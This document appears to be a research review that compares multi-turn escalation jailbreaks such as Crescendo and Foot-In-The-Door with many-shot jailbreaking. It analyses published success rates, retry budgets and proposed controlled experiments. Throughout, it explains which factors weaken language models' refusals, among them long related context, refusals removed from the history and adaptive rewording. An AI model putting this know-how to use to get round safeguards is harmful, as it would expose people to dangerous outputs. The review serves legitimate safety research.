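Suppose a conversation has eight turns of 500 tokens each, only the last two turns are harmful, and a fabricated pair has 250 tokens. Suppose also that the conversation reaches a score of 2.4, which corresponds to about 11 shots on the same curve as before.

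| Matched on | Shots in the baseline | Predicted score | Result for a conversation that scores 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 8 | 2.83 | Somewhat more effective than predicted |
| Tokens | 16 | 2.00 | Somewhat less effective than predicted |
| Harmful content | 2 | 5.66 | Far more effective than predicted |

One measurement thus supports three different conclusions. Turns differ in how much evidence they provide, which complicates the obvious choice of matching on turns. Xie and colleagues proved that longer examples can reduce a model's errors, and Arora and colleagues found that longer examples made learning more efficient in their artificial data. In Arora and colleagues' formula, a turn of a real conversation may have a higher k, the constant for how much one example counts. The number of turns can also overstate how much of the context matters, since Wei and colleagues could repeat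 a successful attack with, on average, only about the later half of its queries.

Matching on tokens makes sense if length itself weakens refusals. Kim and colleagues filled a window of 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples, and found that success depended more on prompt length than on the number of examples. This result may not apply to escalating conversations, because the prompts also contained a hostile instruction and a ten-turn conversation is usually far shorter than the lengths at which success rose most.

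Matching on harmful content fits the Bayesian account best, but it requires someone to decide how harmful each turn is. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) compared models' internal activity during Crescendo conversations with their activity on harmful and harmless text. With the whole conversation in the context, the activity for the final, harmful reply was closer to the harmless kind. With only the last turn in the context, it formed a separate cluster. So the early turns may make the final reply look harmless to the model, rather than act as mildly harmful examples. If the experimenter counts the early turns as zero shots, the simple power law gives no prediction, and the baseline has to be the score measured with no examples.

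Chen and colleagues found that 16 fabricated examples also moved a model's activity towards its usual response to harmless prompts, which weakens the case for two different mechanisms. The number of equivalent shots is how many examples would change one answer's likelihood as much as the conversation does. It doesn't show that the examples and the conversation work in the same way.

### What a surplus could mean

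Even a conversation that beats the curve at equal turns may only have supplied more relevant information. The probability of a compliant reference answer is the product of two things, so in logarithms

log P(answer) = log P(the model complies) + log P(this answer, given that it complies)

A conversation about the answer's subject can raise the second term by introducing facts and vocabulary that appear in the answer, without making the model any more willing to comply. For a 200-token answer, raising each token's probability from 90% to 91% improves the score by 2.2, which is more than the surplus of 1.83 in the worked example.

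One check is to estimate the compliance term separately by sampling replies and having a judge count those that comply. Another is to add a conversation on the same subject that contains the same facts but never escalates. If this conversation produces the same surplus, the cause is relevance. If the escalating version produces a larger surplus, relevance alone doesn't explain it.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

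To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to vary authorship, order, content and adaptivity independently, and score every version against a curve fitted on the same model. They could begin by running live escalations and saving every transcript, including the failures. Keeping only the successes would select conversations that happened to go well, which would appear to show a surplus over the curve even if escalation added nothing.

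The saved transcripts could then supply most of the conditions. To vary authorship, the experimenter would have another model reword the assistant's replies while keeping their content. The wording has to change because an identical transcript gives identical probabilities whoever wrote it. To vary order, the experimenter would make each turn self-contained before shuffling, since a follow-up question may refer to something that has not yet appeared. Some shuffles should leave the last turn in place, because a rising order puts the most harmful turns right before the final request, and the experimenter could mistake an effect of recency for an effect of gradual escalation.

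| Comparison | What a difference would support |
|---|---|
| Unrelated harmless text against no earlier text | Accumulation, through length |
| Unrelated harmful pairs against harmless pairs of equal length | Accumulation, through examples of compliance |
| Harmless turns on the target subject against harmless turns on another | Relevant information |
| Rising order against shuffled order, with the same turns | Organization |
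| The target's own replies against another model's version of them | Authorship |
| A live attack against user messages written in advance, with equal attempts | Search |

Adaptivity is the hardest factor to vary independently of the others, because experimenters can shuffle a conversation's turns only after it ends. A live attacker can also discard failed attempts, so a fair comparison would give the many-shot attack the same number of attempts, each with a new set of examples.

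Crossing the factors matters because the effect of one may depend on another. For example, order might only have an effect when the replies are in the target's own style, and testing one factor at a time would miss this. But comparing success rates can make effects look dependent when they aren't. Suppose the log odds of compliance start at −4 and two changes each add 2. Either change alone raises the probability of compliance from 2% to 12%, but both together raise it to 50%. The changes seem to reinforce each other, although their effects on the log odds only add. The analysis should therefore use log odds wherever possible.

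A search found no study that had run this experiment or scored real escalations against a fitted many-shot curve. Li and colleagues come closest, since they change the order of turns while holding their number fixed, but they report success rates and fit no curve. Zhang and colleagues note that even multi-turn attacks have rarely been compared with each other systematically under fixed conditions. Arora and colleagues suggest that their formula could help predict multi-turn safety failures, but they tested it only on prompts made of separate examples. The likelihood measurements, at least, are feasible now, because researchers can get the necessary probabilities from models with downloadable weights.

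## What long context does without harmful examples

A many-shot prompt adds length and examples of compliance together, so its curve doesn't separate their effects. If length alone weakens refusals, an escalation gets part of its effect from going on for several turns. If it is the examples that weaken refusals, the mostly harmless turns of an escalation should contribute very little.

### Adding harmless text to a request

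*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests long context without harmful examples. The researchers added long passages of harmless text to 80 harmful requests from HarmBench. The passages were on the same subject as the request but did not contain the answer. A classifier judged whether each reply carried out the request.

| Model | Request alone | With long harmless text | Many-shot prompt |
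|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 28.8% | 50.0% |

The researchers conclude that context length is itself a primary cause of weaker refusals, even when the context is harmless. The effect is large on two of the four models. The many-shot results are a doubtful baseline, though, because on Mistral the fabricated pairs did far worse than the bare request. Either the pairs provoked refusals or this was a weak version of the attack.

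Two other results in the same paper are evidence against length as the cause. With 20,000 tokens of context, the attack worked best when the request came first. On Llama, success fell steadily as the request moved towards the end, although the length stayed the same. On Qwen, success was lowest when the request was in the middle, where the model seldom refused but also seldom produced anything harmful, probably because it had missed the request. Many-shot prompts and escalation attacks both put the request last, where harmless text had less effect than when the request came first.

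The effect also depended on relevance, and was much smaller at the same lengths when the researchers gave Llama unrelated web-page code instead of text on the subject. They suspect that related text draws the model's attention away from the request, but they didn't test this. Related text could also make the request look like an ordinary question about a document. The comparison also replaced prose with code, so format may explain part of the difference.

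### Longer prompts against more attempts

Shah and colleagues also asked whether an attacker with a fixed budget of tokens should lengthen the prompt or just try more often. They assumed 100 tokens for the request, so a budget of B tokens buys

N = B / (100 + L)

attempts with L tokens of added text. They ran each request 100 times to estimate its success rate p, calculated the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^N, and averaged over the requests.

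With 10,000 tokens in total, the best choice was about 1,000 tokens of added text, which allows nine attempts instead of 100. With 50,000 tokens, it was about 10,000, which allows five attempts instead of 500. Fewer attempts can work better because repeating a request doesn't help if the model never grants it. If added text raises the success rate on such a request from zero to 20%, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five attempts will succeed.

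These figures come from the formula; the researchers did not run the repeated attacks. The method probably underestimates how well repetition works at the larger budget. A request that succeeds once in 500 attempts will usually show no successes in 100 runs, so its estimated chance of success is zero, even though 500 attempts would produce at least one success 63% of the time. The budget also leaves out the work of writing the harmless text. On the other hand, it ignores the tokens in the model's replies, and counting those would reduce the number of short attempts that fit in the budget.

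### Changing what fills the prompt

Kim and colleagues compared several kinds of filler at matched lengths, including harmless question-and-answer pairs, essays and meaningless placeholder text. The table gives success rates for two of the models they tested. Without filler, Llama complied with about 3% of the requests and Qwen with about 10%.

| Text before the request | Llama-3.1-70B, about 2,000 tokens | Llama-3.1-70B, about 127,000 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, about 2,000 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, about 127,000 tokens |
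|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful pairs | 4% | 85% | 9% | 87% |
| Harmless pairs | 90% | 33% | 8% | 71% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 29% | 68% | 8% | 50% |
| Meaningless pairs | 61% | 76% | 18% | 10% |
| Essays | 21% | 15% | 10% | 68% |
| Meaningless prose | 47% | 95% | 14% | 18% |

They conclude that context length matters most and that the content of the examples hardly matters. The attacks did work without harmful examples. The number of examples also made little difference to the Llama model near the maximum length, where it complied with 80% to 88% of requests whether 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful pairs filled the window.

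But the table doesn't support the rest of the conclusion. At 127,000 tokens, success on the same Llama model ranged from 15% to 95% depending on the filler, and the ranking of the fillers differed between the two models. Success also didn't grow steadily with length. At about 32,000 tokens, harmful, harmless and meaningless pairs all had success rates of about 4% or less on Llama, far below the rates for harmless and meaningless pairs at 2,000 tokens. At about 8,000 tokens, success depended heavily on the number of harmful pairs. It was 6% with 8 pairs, 2% with 32 and 68% with 128.

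A bigger problem is that all these comparisons used one of the hostile opening instructions, so they measure how filler affects a jailbreak that is already in the prompt. Kim and colleagues report results with an ordinary instruction only for harmful pairs, so their experiments don't show that harmless text weakens refusals without a hostile instruction. In the tests with harmful pairs and an ordinary instruction, none of the six main models complied with more than 2% of requests at any tested length up to 64 pairs, or about 16,000 tokens. At 512 pairs, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 92% and Llama-3.1-70B with 78%, but the two smaller Llama models still complied with none.

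Harmless pairs working better than harmful ones is odd, because in-context learning would predict the opposite. Llama-3.1-8B fit that prediction before its instruction tuning, when harmful pairs raised the success rate and harmless ones did not, but the pattern reversed after tuning. Kim and colleagues suggest that any series of answered questions encourages a tuned model to answer the next one. Another explanation is that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking, so openly harmful pairs may have triggered that training while harmless pairs did not.

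In one of their side results, the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answers on Llama-3.1-8B kept falling as the number of shots grew, while the success rate stayed close to zero. They note that this measure tends to fall in longer contexts anyway. Part of the baseline's many-shot curve may therefore reflect text becoming more predictable, not the model becoming readier to comply. An experimenter could check this by scoring the same harmful answer after harmless pairs of equal length.

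### When the model loses track

Long prompts also make models less capable, which can distort a refusal rate in either direction. A model may overlook the request and so not refuse it, or try to comply and fail at the task.

Shah and colleagues tried to deal with this by reporting both how often a model avoided an explicit refusal and how often it carried out the request. The non-refusal rate was consistently higher, which they take as confirmation that safety fails before ability does. But a successful reply is almost always also a non-refusal, so the non-refusal rate would be higher whatever the cause. The rise in successful replies on Llama and Qwen is better evidence, because a model needs some ability to produce them. On Mistral, non-refusals rose while successful replies fell slightly, which does look like a loss of ability.

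The problem is worse for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of random text to agents' instructions. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%, but its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% of harmful tasks at first but far fewer at 200,000 tokens (about 10% according to the paper's abstract, about half the original rate according to its main text). By then it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks, so the drop in refusals did not make it more dangerous. GPT-5's refusal rate was very high throughout.

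Newer chat models mostly still refuse harmful requests when the added text is unrelated. As a control for a different attack, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, placed 100 harmful requests word for word inside unrelated book text and told 15 models to act on the inserted text. The average share of safe responses was 100% with no book text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. At 64,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%, while the other 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed at 91% or higher.

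These rates somewhat overstate the models' safety, because any response that didn't fully carry out the request counted as safe, even if the model had overlooked the request. In a matching test with harmless requests, GPT-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 95% to 75% at 64,000 tokens, so some of its safe responses to harmful requests may also have been oversights.

### Evidence that the examples matter

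In Anil and colleagues' tests, examples about discrimination failed to unlock requests about deception, but the same number of varied examples succeeded, a difference that length can't explain. Two later studies also changed the content of the examples. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, the attack succeeded more often on every model as the share of harmful demonstrations grew, as expected if harmless examples count as evidence against a harmful pattern. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on Llama at short lengths, perhaps because of the hostile instruction they used.

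Chen and colleagues added one example of safe behaviour to the end of many-shot prompts. This made the prompts only slightly longer but substantially reduced the attack's success rate. Anil and colleagues had placed 20 refusals at the start of their prompts, with very little effect, so the position of safe examples may matter more than their number.

### The length of a ten-turn conversation

A search found no measured token counts for escalation conversations, but the lengths of the fabricated pairs allow a rough estimate. In most of their comparisons, Kim and colleagues used a set of harmful pairs that averages about 250 tokens a pair, and their set with the longest pairs averages about 1,000. At those lengths, ten turns would take 2,500 to 10,000 tokens, and the four-step escalations that Li and colleagues tested would take 1,000 to 4,000.

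Some long-context effects start well beyond this range. With an ordinary instruction, even harmful pairs had little effect on Kim and colleagues' models until the prompt was close to 128,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

Other effects of harmless context appear at lengths typical of an escalation. In the Haystack study's budget calculation, the best lengths were 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. In Kim and colleagues' tests, essays were most effective on Llama-3.1-70B at about 8,000 tokens, where the success rate reached 91%. An escalation's shortness therefore doesn't rule out an effect of harmless context. A stronger reason for doubt is that those results depended on putting the request first or on a hostile instruction, and Crescendo does neither. But Crescendo does surround the request with text on the same subject, which was the more effective kind in the Haystack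 study.

The closest test at the scale of a conversation found the opposite effect. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine commercial models for 60 borderline opinions, such as which institution of a certain kind deserves a particular criticism. In one condition, the user first asked a neutral factual question on the same subject and received an answer. This exchange lowered compliance with the request that followed on all nine models, by 17.8 percentage points overall. Compliance fell from 29.3% to 10.8% on Claude Opus 5 and from 24.7% to 0.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

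The models mostly declined these questions because they lacked grounds for a verdict, so the result may not carry over to dangerous requests. It also comes from one exchange, and ten might have a different effect. Still, an experimenter has to measure the effect of harmless turns on the subject, and can't assume that they add a little to an attack or even nothing.

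## Direct comparisons of escalation and many-shot prompts

The best-known direct comparison of the two attacks comes from the original Crescendo study. Russinovich and colleagues ran several attacks against GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, which were leading models in early 2024 but are now generations old. They used 50 harmful tasks from AdvBench, a public collection of such requests, and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The table covers the four attacks they ran ten separate times on each task.

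| Attack | GPT-4, average success per run | GPT-4, tasks broken at least once in ten runs | Gemini Pro, average success per run | Gemini Pro, tasks broken at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Many-shot prompt | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |

Crescendo's success rate was 19 percentage points higher than the many-shot prompt's on GPT-4 and 47 points higher on Gemini Pro. The abstract reports Crescendo's advantage over the other attacks as 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro, but those figures express each gap as a percentage of Crescendo's own success rate.

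At face value, this is strong evidence against the accumulation hypothesis. A conversation of at most ten mostly harmless turns beat the many-shot prompt, which contained 100 openly harmful examples. If the comparison were fair, each turn would, on average, have more effect than ten examples.

### Whether the comparison was fair

Russinovich and colleagues reconstructed the many-shot attack for this test because Anil and colleagues had not released code. The public model that Anil and colleagues suggested for writing examples produced none that worked, so Russinovich and colleagues took harmful examples from GPTFuzz, a public dataset. The recommended 128 examples came to about 33,000 tokens, too many for the standard GPT-4 of the time, so they used a version with a larger context window and cut the number of examples to 100.

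These examples may have been weak. Other researchers' many-shot prompts have sometimes done worse than the bare request, as on Mistral in the Haystack study. A curve fitted across prompt lengths would help settle this, but Russinovich and colleagues tested only one length. Their results don't show whether success was still rising at 100 examples, as it was for Claude 2.0 at 205, or how many examples would have matched Crescendo.

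The scoring also favoured Crescendo. A many-shot attempt gave the judge one reply to score, while a Crescendo run, with its ten rounds and ten rephrasings, counted as a success if the judge passed any reply. In the published algorithm a refused question uses up a round, which would limit a run to ten replies. If refusals didn't count, the limit would be twenty. More replies also give the judge more chances to pass one by mistake. If it wrongly passed 2% of replies, a run of ten would produce a false success 18% of the time. Russinovich and colleagues reviewed the highest-scoring replies by hand to limit such errors.

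After each reply in a Crescendo attack, the attacking model also received the judge's rating of how complete the task was, which it could use to write the next request. Crescendo could therefore adapt its requests to the standard later used to score it, while the many-shot prompt had no such feedback.

The study's results can be compared at a roughly equal number of replies, since ten many-shot attempts produce ten replies, about as many as a single Crescendo run. On GPT-4, at least one of ten many-shot attempts succeeded on 86% of the tasks, while a single Crescendo run succeeded 56% of the time. On Gemini Pro, the figures were 88% and 83%. The many-shot prompt therefore had the higher success rate on both models.

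This correction is crude and probably overcompensates. The first few replies in a Crescendo run are preparation, with little chance of success, and a 100-example prompt of some 26,000 tokens is probably much longer than a whole Crescendo conversation. But the correction does show that the ranking depends on whether the budget is counted in runs, replies or tokens. The benchmark establishes that Crescendo was a more effective attack as its inventors ran it, but not that a conversation moves a model further toward compliance than the context it accumulates would on its own.

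Like Crescendo, the Contextual Interaction Attack leads up to the harmful request with a series of questions, but its questions are all written in advance. On GPT-4 it did about as well as the many-shot prompt and much worse than Crescendo. Crescendo's lead may therefore come partly from adapting to replies and retrying, though the two attacks also use different questions.

### How attempts inflate success

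The many-shot prompt succeeded in 37% of runs on GPT-4, and ten runs broke 86% of the tasks. If all tasks were equally difficult, ten runs would have broken 1 − 0.63^10 = 99% of them. The shortfall means that success was concentrated in some tasks. Extra attempts add nothing on a task that the attack has already broken, and very little on one where it almost never works. For a given average success rate, the figure calculated by assuming equal difficulty is therefore an upper limit, and the real figure falls further below it the more the tasks differ in difficulty.

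Suppose, for example, that 14% of the tasks were immune and the attack had a 43% chance of succeeding per run on each of the others. The average success rate would be 37% per run, and about 86% of the tasks would break within ten runs, as in the benchmark.

The average alone can give a misleading ranking. On GPT-4, PAIR had a higher success rate per run than the many-shot prompt (40% against 37%) but broke fewer tasks in ten runs (76% against 86%). *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that makes small random changes to a request's text did worse on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreaks, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

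They explain such reversals by the spread of success rates across tasks. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two constants a and b. For large N, this gives

share of tasks broken within N attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] N^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The share of unbroken tasks shrinks as a power of N, and a sets the speed. When many tasks have success rates close to zero, a is small and progress is slow. Using 100 attempts per task, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, against 12 for a simpler baseline.

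Their model also shows that ten runs are too few to learn much about the hardest tasks. A beta distribution with a = 1.04 and b = 1.77 fits the many-shot results on GPT-4 as well as assuming that 14% of tasks were immune. But it predicts that 100 attempts would break more than 98% of the tasks, whereas with immune tasks the figure would stay at 86% however many attempts were made.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, study the same problem from the side of failure. If P is the chance that a reply to a given task is safe, the share of tasks still unbroken after k attempts is the average of P^k. Two patterns can follow:

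- If some tasks have a P arbitrarily close to 1, the unbroken share falls slowly, as a power of k.
- If even the safest task has some minimum chance of a harmful reply, the unbroken share falls exponentially.

They found that text strings optimised to produce compliance could move small and mid-sized open models from the slow pattern to the fast one. A stronger commercial model stayed close to the slow pattern even under attack.

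This suggests a way to tell whether an attack succeeds through search or by changing the model's behaviour. More attempts give an attacker more chances on each task but do not change P. A conversation that changes the model's behaviour should lower P, even on the hardest tasks. To check this, researchers would have to repeat the same conversation many times and publish the success rate for each task. *EvalSafetyGap* only recommends that studies choose their attempt budgets in advance and report results at those budgets.

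### Multi-turn against single-turn attacks

More studies compare multi-turn attacks with other kinds of single-turn attacks. Most have little bearing on accumulation, because the multi-turn attacker also gets more attempts.

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reports one of the largest gaps. Its attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B on 35% of tasks with a single turn and on 86% with up to five. A second language model disguises a harmful request. If the target refuses, that model reads the refusal and tries a new version in the same conversation, so each turn until the first success is another attempt at the same task.

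If each attempt has a 35% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.65^5), so retries alone could account for nearly all of the gain. Real retries would probably do somewhat worse than 88% because tasks differ in difficulty, and some of the gain may come from what the attacker learned from the refusals.

Reddy and colleagues suggest that long interactions wear down the target's defences, but their results don't require this explanation, and the content of the conversations makes it doubtful. By the last turn, the context consists mostly of failed requests. If a model treats its context as evidence about how the assistant behaves, a series of refusals should make compliance less likely.

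To test whether the conversation adds anything, an experimenter could send each rewritten request in a new conversation. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) makes roughly this comparison. It allows each multi-turn attack one attempt of up to five turns and gives single-turn attacks about the same number of calls to the target. One of the single-turn attacks, PAIR, uses its failed attempts to refine the next prompt but keeps them out of the target's context.

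Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, come closer to testing accumulation, because their conversations are written in advance and don't adapt. They built 10,389 attacks with two to six user messages each. For comparison, they had ADV-LLM write single-turn attacks with the same harmful aims. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and the gap widened as the number of turns grew. In some categories where single-turn attacks did badly, six-turn attacks succeeded up to 45 percentage points more often.

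A script can't react to refusals, so retries within the conversation don't explain the advantage. But Song and colleagues built the collection from scripts that had succeeded against several models, while the single-turn attacks came from a different generator. That selection may explain part of the gap. The 45-point figure also comes from the five categories with the lowest single-turn success, and categories picked for a low score on one test tend to score higher on another. Even if success does rise with the number of turns, a six-turn script has more context and more room for gradual steps than a two-turn script, so the result fits both the accumulation and the organization hypotheses.

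The choice of judge adds further uncertainty. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the safety classifier Llama Guard counted 83% of MultiBreak's attacks as successful on the first attempt, while GPT-4o-mini counted 27%. That gap is larger than the largest gain that Song and colleagues report from extra turns. On a sample of these replies, human raters agreed with Llama Guard far more often than with GPT-4o-mini, but Llama Guard also marked 60% of the harmless replies as harmful.

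Removing the interaction doesn't always weaken an attack. *M2S* turned conversations written by human attackers into single prompts, which in the best case succeeded 17.5 percentage points more often than the originals, although the new format may itself act as a jailbreak. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), researchers trained a model to attack an AI agent. The attacker's success rate in training peaked at 73% with a single message and at 77% with up to three.

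### Equal budgets and judges

*MT-JailBench* is the most careful of these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues varied the budget and the judge separately, and also combined the ten-exchange limit with the requirement that all three judges agree.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 67% | 18% | 64% | 46% |
| X-Teaming | 60% | 25% | 59% | 39% |
| Chain of Attack | 45% | 11% | 40% | 35% |
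| ActorBreaker | 20% | 11% | 18% | 19% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 18% | 8% | 29% | 23% |

With the same limit on exchanges, the attacks' success rates against GPT-4o ranged from 18% to 67%. This counts against the simplest form of the accumulation hypothesis, in which only the number of turns matters. However, the attacks differ in how much harmful or relevant material they draw out of the target, so the table doesn't rule out a version of the hypothesis based on content.

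Gradual escalation is not enough by itself either. Foot-In-The-Door also moves towards its goal in small steps, but on GPT-4o it succeeded about a quarter as often as Crescendo. If the order of the turns contributes to Crescendo's success, it must do so in combination with something else, such as how the requests are worded or how closely they build on the target's last reply.

To find out which parts of an attack matter, Zhang and colleagues replaced one component of Crescendo at a time with the equivalent from another attack. Replacing the component that writes the user's messages had the largest effect, substantially reducing the attack's success. Replacing the components that reword failed messages and that decide when to retry or start again had more moderate effects.

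Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks, both write each message after reading the conversation so far. The other three plan their messages before it begins. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference in strength. If so, the advantage comes from fitting the requests to the replies, which a many-shot prompt can't do. But replacing the message writer changes the content, order and adaptivity of the conversation all at once, so the test can't show which of them matters.

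How an attack uses its retries can also make a large difference. A hybrid that kept Crescendo's message writer but took its other components from X-Teaming did better than both originals on 19 of 21 models. On several of them, it beat Crescendo by more than 20 percentage points with the budget controlled. That gap is larger than Crescendo's lead over the many-shot prompt on GPT-4, even though the hybrid and Crescendo write their messages in the same way.

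Zhang and colleagues did not include a many-shot attack, so their results can't show whether any of these conversations does better than the many-shot curve. The results are better evidence about the search explanation, because they show how much success rates can change depending on how an attack is controlled.

### Removing the early turns

If accumulated context drives an attack, deleting the early part of a successful conversation should weaken the attack. Wei and colleagues tested this on successful conversations of up to five turns from X-Teaming and TROJail, an attack whose message writer is trained by reinforcement learning. They removed some of the user's messages from the beginning and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the target wrote new replies. They looked for the shortest remaining sequence that reached about the same score.

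More than half of the two-turn attacks needed only their last message. In a larger test, 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming needed 51% of their messages on average. The early turns may still have helped the attacker find the later messages. The later messages also worked without being adapted to the new replies.

The method probably somewhat underestimates the length of the necessary part, because replies vary from one run to the next and each additional length tested adds another chance of a lucky success. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each turn contributes equally. Russinovich and colleagues' own, much smaller turn-removal tests also involve the question of who wrote the earlier replies.

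Another experiment took attacks that had failed after five turns and gave them five more. Continuing from the full conversation raised X-Teaming's success rate by 9 percentage points on average across six models. Going back to the most promising turn raised it by 10.5 points with all of that turn's history and by 17 points with only the necessary history. ActorBreaker's success rate rose by 19 points with only the necessary history and by 14 points with either of the other two methods.

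Less context therefore worked better, the opposite of what we would expect if attacks worked through the volume of context alone. This result conflicts less with the idea that a model treats its context as evidence, because the deleted turns may have contained refusals or cautious replies that counted against compliance. Extra search may also explain part of the gain, because finding the shorter history took more queries and the attack continued from a new reply that had already scored well.

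### Results on current models

The same experiments also tested models released in 2026. Within five turns, X-Teaming succeeded on 14% of HarmBench tasks against GPT-5.6 Luna, 24% against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 47% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. With five more turns and the shortened history, these rates rose to 34%, 43% and 64%. Multi-turn attacks still work on recent models, although the older Llama-3.3-70B was far more vulnerable, with X-Teaming succeeding on 81% of tasks within five turns.

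Cisco compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on commercial models. The success rate rose from 2.2% with single-turn attacks to 11.2% with multi-turn attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.7% to 24.7% on GPT-5.4. These increases could come from the conversation itself or from repeated attempts. If all requests were equally difficult, about five independent attempts at the single-turn rate would match the multi-turn result on Claude Opus 4.5, and about ten would match it on GPT-5.4. If difficulty varied, it would take more attempts. Multi-turn success on Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode turned on.

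The developers describe progress more generally in their own reports. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 is comparable to Sonnet 4.6 overall but tends to raise concerns about a request's ultimate goal earlier in a conversation. That could help more against escalation than against a many-shot prompt, which is openly harmful from the start. A search of system cards and institute reports found no tests of both attacks on the same current model.

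## Experiments that hold the number of turns fixed and change their order

Two whole attacks differ in wording, length, order and number of attempts, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of order. Li and colleagues tried to isolate it by fixing the number of turns and changing what filled them. Two of their experiments tested the accumulation hypothesis against the organization hypothesis. In all their experiments, GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success.

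### Ten turns of escalation against ten turns of insistence

The first experiment used the Foot-In-The-Door attack (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025), in which an attacking model writes a series of requests in advance, each a little more harmful than the last, ending with the real request. Li and colleagues tried each of 100 harmful requests from the public collection JailbreakBench in three ways: asking directly, asking and then repeating the request with minor rewording up to ten times in the same conversation (persistence), and running Foot-In-The-Door with a budget of ten turns.

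| Target model | Direct request | Persistence | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Escalation outperformed persistence by 35 to 59 percentage points, far more than chance would produce with 100 requests. The crudest form of the accumulation hypothesis, that any ten turns weaken a model equally, is therefore wrong. If it were right, the last two columns would be about the same.

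But the persistence control fills the context with refusals, which count as evidence against compliance, so it isn't neutral. Foot-In-The-Door deletes refused requests from the history, so the target's context contains no refusals. An accumulation hypothesis based on the number of compliant examples therefore predicts the same gap. The two conditions probably also differed in length, because Li and colleagues matched the number of turns rather than tokens, and a refusal is usually much shorter than a full answer.

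Persistence raised the direct request's success rate by only two to six percentage points, surprisingly little for up to ten retries. If each attempt succeeded independently at the direct rate, ten attempts would succeed at least once on 72% of requests for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.3-70B, close to what escalation achieved. For the other two models, the same calculation gives 98% or more, which is higher than escalation. These figures are upper limits, because some requests are much harder than others. Still, they are high enough that the experiment needed another control, in which the attacker sends each rewording in a new conversation.

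The rewording may also have changed the requests too little. AutoAdv disguises the request in a new way after each refusal, and its success rate more than doubled within five turns even though the refusals stayed in the context. So an attack can still succeed when the context is full of refusals, and part of the gap between escalation and persistence may come from better-written requests.

### What the original foot-in-the-door tests add

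Li and colleagues ran Foot-In-The-Door with its default settings, which include two ways to recover from a refusal. The attack either inserts a request of intermediate harmfulness or, if the target's previous answer was too cautious, asks the target to revise that answer. Neither method is in itself part of ordering the requests by increasing harmfulness.

Weng and colleagues measured how much the recovery steps contribute by removing them and keeping the rising levels of harmfulness. The full attack used 12 levels, three attempts per request and 16 queries on average, and succeeded on 94% of JailbreakBench requests across seven models.

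| Target model | Full attack | Without the recovery steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 75% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 59% |
| Qwen2-7B | 95% | 76% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 94% | 80% |

Without the recovery steps, the rising series still worked more than half the time, but on Llama-3-8B those steps added 39 points. If they added as much in Li and colleagues' test on Llama-3, the rising series alone would beat persistence by about 20 points, not 59. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different numbers of turns and attempts.

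Another test by Weng and colleagues comes close to holding the number of turns fixed. They took the histories of 12-level attacks and kept either the last few levels, such as 9 to 12, or the first few followed by a jump to the last, such as 1, 2, 3 and 12. With the same number of requests, the version with the late levels worked much better. They conclude that the increase from level to level has to be smooth.

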